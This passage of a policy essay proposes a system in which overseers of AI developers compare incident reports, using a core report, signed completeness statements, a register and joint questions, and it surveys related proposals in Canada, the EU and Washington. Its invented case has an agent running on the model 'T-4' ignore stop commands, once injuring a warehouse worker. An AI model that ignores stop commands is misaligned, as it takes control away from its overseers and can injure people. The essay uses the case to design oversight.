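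A duty to report can also discourage a company from looking for problems. Kolt and colleagues warn that developers obliged to disclose the results of safety tests may test less rigorously. Anthropic found its fourth incident only after it chose to widen its search, and a company that expected a fine for each discovery might not have widened it. Kolt and colleagues propose combining protection from liability for companies that report with penalties for careless or deliberate misreporting. This rewards companies for reporting what they find but does little about those that avoid finding anything. A separate duty to test would address this, and the EU's AI Act already imposes one on providers of the most capable models.

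## What would a working cross-check of AI developers look like?

A working cross-check would have seven parts: a core report that goes to every overseer, a signed statement that the report is complete, a register of who received what, a waiver or legal gateway that lets overseers share information, a team that compares what they received, a joint question to the developer when accounts differ, and a penalty for misleading answers. Most of these exist in other fields, but no group of AI overseers has combined them. A hypothetical incident shows how they would fit together.

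Tarnwell, an imaginary developer in California, releases a model called T-4 in February 2027. On 2 March an agent running on T-4 ignores a stop command in a Rotterdam warehouse and keeps moving shelves, badly injuring a worker's hand. Six overseers have an interest in the accident: the EU's AI Office, the state offices that receive incident reports in California, New York and Illinois, NIST, and the UK's AISI, which tested the model before release.

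In January, during an internal test, the same model had kept working for 40 minutes after engineers told it to stop. The test hurt nobody and no law required a report, but Tarnwell's researchers sent NIST a voluntary notice of a control incident. They used the model's internal code name, Heron.

### The core report

New York and Illinois expect a report within 72 hours, so on 5 March Tarnwell sends all six overseers the same short document. It contains:

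- every name and version number the company uses for the model;
- when the event began and when staff noticed it;
- what happened and whom it harmed;
- any earlier event of the same kind, whether or not the company reported it;
- what the company does not yet know.

Overseers with their own questions receive separate annexes. Later versions of the report are numbered so that nobody mistakes the fuller version dated 17 March, California's deadline, for a contradiction of the first.

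Drug companies have used a common dossier for applications in the EU, Japan and the United States since the early 2000s. The first of its five modules differs by region, and the other four cover summaries, manufacturing quality, laboratory and animal studies, and clinical trials. A common format doesn't guarantee that each regulator receives the same contents, but an empty section is easier to notice than a missing document that regulators didn't know to expect.

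The nearest equivalent for AI is the reporting framework that the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, launched for the G7 in February 2025. Companies answer a standard questionnaire about how they assess risks, secure their models and handle incidents, and the OECD publishes the answers, so every overseer can read the same text. About 20 organisations took part in the first round, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. But participation is voluntary and the answers describe general practices, so they would not have covered the warehouse accident. A separate 2025 OECD framework for describing AI incidents has 29 criteria, seven of them essential, but it would need more technical detail to describe a loss of control.

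Developers could also file a baseline in advance. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, suggests that they report the expected dates of a training run, the computing power, the data and the capability they expect to reach. Computing power, data and capability tend to rise together, so a developer that reported an enormous training run and a modest model would face questions. Belfield also proposes that developers name the outside testers in advance and state how many weeks they will have, which overseers could check when the model comes out. He argues that this would take little extra work because a company planning a training run already has the information. Some of it is commercially sensitive, so he would let companies give the full version only to trusted bodies such as their home governments.

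If all six overseers receive the same core report, a fact that Tarnwell leaves out is missing from all six files, and comparing them won't reveal the omission. The core report therefore has to come with a claim that someone can test.

### The signature

Tarnwell's head of safety signs a statement that she has asked the relevant teams and knows of no omitted fact that an overseer would need in order to understand the event. She must also list anything the company is withholding, such as classified or privileged material, and say why. She has spoken to the product team but not to the researchers, so she writes "none" under earlier events.

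The FDA requires makers of many medical devices to declare that their submissions are accurate and leave out no material fact. Chief executives of companies listed in the United States certify their companies' financial reports. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint for federal law by the Washington advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would require each AI developer to name an officer responsible for its safety framework. Overseers could then hold that officer to account, but they would not have a signature on each report.

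The signature matters because American law treats lying and staying silent differently. The federal false-statements law also covers concealing a material fact, but courts have generally required prosecutors to show that the defendant had a duty to disclose it. If the signer states that a disclosure is complete, a deliberate omission makes that statement false. Prosecutors would still have to prove that the signer knew about the omission. The statement should name the people the signer asked, to make ignorance a weaker excuse.

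### The register

The register gives each document one line and none of its contents:

| Date | Document | Model | Recipient | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 January | Control incident notice | Heron | NIST | 7c1e |
| 5 March | Core report, version 1 | T-4 (Heron) | All six | a94f |
| 17 March | Core report, version 2 | T-4 (Heron) | All six | 03bd |

A *fingerprint* is a string of characters that a standard program calculates from a file. Changing a single letter of the file produces a different fingerprint. Real fingerprints are much longer than these, so two different files practically never share one. The six overseers can therefore compare fingerprints to confirm that they hold the same core report without showing it to each other.

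EU medicines law offers a rough precedent for this kind of cross-check. A company applying to sell a drug must list the other member states reviewing an application for the same drug and disclose any refusals, including those outside the EU, and the reasons for them. No law requires AI developers to tell one overseer what they have told another.

The register can start without legislation if the developer keeps it. An overseer would ask Tarnwell to attach a list of what it has sent to other official bodies about the same model. Tarnwell is free to describe most of its own correspondence, so no official has to disclose anything. Each overseer then checks that the list includes everything Tarnwell sent it, and if anything is missing, the list is incomplete. The AI Office could probably make the list compulsory by including it in a formal request for information. Classified assessments would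 stay off the list, and developers might send fewer voluntary notices if each one appeared there. A promise not to use such notices in enforcement would reduce that risk.

### The comparison and the joint question

In January Tarnwell signed a standing waiver that lets named officials in the six bodies discuss its reports. Waivers in merger cases normally cover one deal, but this one covers every incident until Tarnwell withdraws it. Without the waiver, the state offices could still compare some reports, because New York's law lets officials there send their reports to California.

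Each of the six overseers names one official to the comparison team, and one of those officials chairs it, as the home supervisor does in a supervisory college for banks. If six developers each sent ten documents a year to all six bodies, the team would have 60 lines to check, one per document, or little more than one a week. Finding people for the team is hard, because the AI Office has only about 40 staff in its AI safety unit, according to New York Times reporting summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

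On 12 March the team's Californian member notices the January line. The core report lists Heron as another name for T-4 but mentions no earlier event. The line is enough to justify a question, so NIST does not have to show him the notice. AISI's test records show the model stopping on command every time, but they don't settle the matter because the institute tested a later version than the one the researchers used in January.

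The team writes one letter on behalf of all six bodies, asking Tarnwell to list every occasion since 1 October on which any version of the model failed to stop when told to, and to say which official bodies it informed. The team also asks for the logs, so that it does not have to rely on the company's explanation the way the SEC's examiners relied on Madoff's. The letter does not mention January, so Tarnwell cannot tell which event prompted it and limit its answer to that event. The AI Office sends the same text as a formal request, so that Tarnwell has a legal duty to answer.

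The EPA and California successfully pressured Volkswagen together. AI overseers have no agreed procedure for doing the same, and CAISI and AISI could not on their own compel a developer to reply.

Tarnwell answers on 2 April. It reports the January event and a December event that its engineers found while searching the logs. Its head of safety signs a corrected core report.

If the researchers had told nobody in January, the register would have given the team no reason to write. Overseers should therefore send the same question after every loss of control, even if the register contains nothing odd.

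### The penalty

The AI Office accepts that the head of safety did not know about January and does not fine the company. Tarnwell repairs the fault in May and sends all six overseers the same final report. The team records the discrepancy, its cause and the correction. Over several years, such records would show how often comparison finds a discrepancy, a figure that bank and securities regulators have never published.

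If she had known, Tarnwell's legal position would depend on whom it had misled. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk but exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. Its maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. The AI Act's fines for misleading answers are much larger and could reach €300 million for a company with worldwide sales of €10 billion. In the United States, a false statement to NIST could be a crime even though the report was voluntary.

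The European Commission has used a similar power in merger cases. In 2014, when Facebook wanted to buy WhatsApp, it told the Commission that it could not reliably match users' accounts across the two services. In 2016 WhatsApp announced that it might link users' phone numbers to their Facebook accounts. The Commission found that Facebook staff had known in 2014 that matching was technically possible, and in 2017 it fined the company €110 million. Officials caught the misleading answer by comparing it with what the company did next, and no other overseer was involved.

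| Part | What is missing for AI | Can it start without a new law? |
|---|---|---|
| Core report | An agreed form; the state laws ask for little more than a date and a summary | Yes, if developers and overseers accept one form |
| Signed statement | A duty to sign | Yes, by agreement |
| Register | Anyone who keeps one | Yes, if the developer keeps it |
| Waiver or gateway | A standing waiver; a clear route from California to foreign overseers | The waiver can; a gateway cannot |
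| Comparing team | Staff with this job | Yes |
| Joint question | An agreed procedure | Yes, but only a regulator can compel an answer |
| Penalty | Fines outside the EU that would worry a large developer; clear cover for voluntary reports | No |

Developers would benefit somewhat from the voluntary parts, since one core report would replace several overlapping ones. A company with something to hide would benefit much less and could refuse to take part, so the AI Office's formal requests would be important from the start.

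### Proposals for an international body

Canada wants a new body, the Technology Stability Board. In September its AI minister, Evan Solomon, said he had discussed an AI safety organisation with his international counterparts (The Canadian Press, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*, 2026). On 3 December he called for one to be set up very quickly (Karadeglija, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*, 2026). The prime minister, Mark Carney, is also promoting the idea.

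The board's name echoes the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 created in 2009 and Carney chaired from 2011 to 2018. That board cannot compel a bank to do anything, but it helped design a standard report on the world's largest banks. Since 2013 the banks' home supervisors have sent the data to a hub at the Bank for International Settlements in Basel, which shares confidential reports with the participating authorities. An AI version would supply both a core report and a register. But home supervisors collect the banks' data under their own legal powers. Most of the leading AI developers are American, and CAISI has no such powers.

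Finland and Norway lead a wider initiative, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). In it, leaders of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission call for mandatory testing before release, with enough access for independent evaluators, and shared reporting of serious safety incidents. They also want UN members to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and convene governments when models cross capability thresholds.

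Shared incident reporting would help a cross-check sooner than the institution would, because the signatories could start it among themselves. Verification could eventually give overseers evidence that developers had not selected, but the leaders have so far agreed only to explore it. The published list of signatories does not include the United States, the UK, China or France. The Commission's signature is therefore the most useful, since its AI Office can demand answers from American companies.

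The United States rejected any push to regulate AI during the UN General Assembly in September, according to The Canadian Press' *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026). President Trump has dismissed the existential risks of AI as a "hoax", Uuk notes, and Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, acknowledged that the administration objects to international regulation for the sake of innovation. But the administration's own Super Intelligence Force has demanded reports of AI incidents. The administration seems to object to other governments' rules, so it might accept an exchange of registers more readily than a treaty.

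After Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November elections, the EU renewed its push. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, sees cooperation with Congress as an opening for talks on worldwide rules, though a slow one, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises.

### Proposals in Brussels

Three campaign groups, the Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, wrote to EU leaders in November with the support of two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. According to Uuk, they complained that the AI Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, including ones about computing power and test results, and to back Canada's board.

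Letting overseers measure things for themselves would help more than any new forum, because they would not depend on the developer having told someone else the truth. A measurement of computing power would also fit with Belfield's baseline. The main obstacle is capacity. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament from von der Leyen's party, has said enforcement is below the level he would like. Uuk also relays New York Times reporting that the commissioners have not decided whether to regulate more strictly, given the economic cost if other countries do not follow.

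A smaller proposal would need no international agreement. The Commission now also supervises ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law for online platforms. Lena-Maria Böswald of the think tank interface recommends that the AI Office and the team enforcing that law connect their risk assessments so that both work from a shared list of risks. OpenAI would then find it harder to describe the same risk differently to each team.

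### Proposals in Washington

In October, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* on a plan by Americans for Responsible Innovation that would have developers tell the government how they use AI to build new AI. The group had described such a scheme in its August blueprint. Large developers would file confidential quarterly reports on the automation of their research, with figures that an examiner could audit, and would report any material change within four business days. The scheme would cover companies that spend at least $100 million a year on training and have started to train a model with at least 10²⁶ computing operations.

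This blueprint would support a cross-check better than the other American proposals. California already receives summaries of internal-use risk, so federal and state officials would both receive regular reports on overlapping subjects. The blueprint also plans for government tests alongside inspections of a company's safety practices. Tests could reveal that a model had crossed a danger threshold and the developer hadn't responded, and inspections could reveal that the developer had never run certain tests. If private examiners are added later, two would assess each kind of risk and the government would resolve their disagreements. But compliance with the federal rules would satisfy any equivalent or weaker state requirement, so California might lose its summaries and the federal government might have nothing to compare with its own reports.

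Some proposals could weaken this cross-check by overriding state AI laws. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that Senate negotiators have drafted a bill that would let the government block unsafe models and override state laws. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, explains that OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint would write the state laws' requirements into federal law, strengthen CAISI and then pre-empt the states. Officials might learn more from one detailed federal report than from three brief state ones, but a developer would then have to mislead only one American regulator.

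Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other groups asked Senate leaders in September to keep strong state laws and make independent audits compulsory. They wrote that companies had not been fully transparent about losing control of unreleased models. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* that the Federal Trade Commission would enforce disclosure requirements under another Senate measure. A draft House bill, the Great American AI Act, would require disclosures, a form of outside audit and whistleblower protections. The House Democrats' AI commission opposed it within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

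In *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024) proposed a central clearinghouse for reports of dangerous AI capabilities. Congress would appoint a coordinator to receive the reports and pass the important ones to the agencies able to respond. They modeled this on how security researchers report software flaws. Outside researchers could submit reports as well as developers, so the coordinator could receive evidence that contradicted a company's account. They warned that vague definitions could lead companies to send too many reports or too few.

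O'Brien and colleagues designed the system to speed up the response to a danger, and did not ask the coordinator to check reports against each other. The system would also cover only the United States. But if the coordinator had a register and a duty to compare reports, it could do much of the work of Tarnwell's six officials, at least for the reports that reach Washington.
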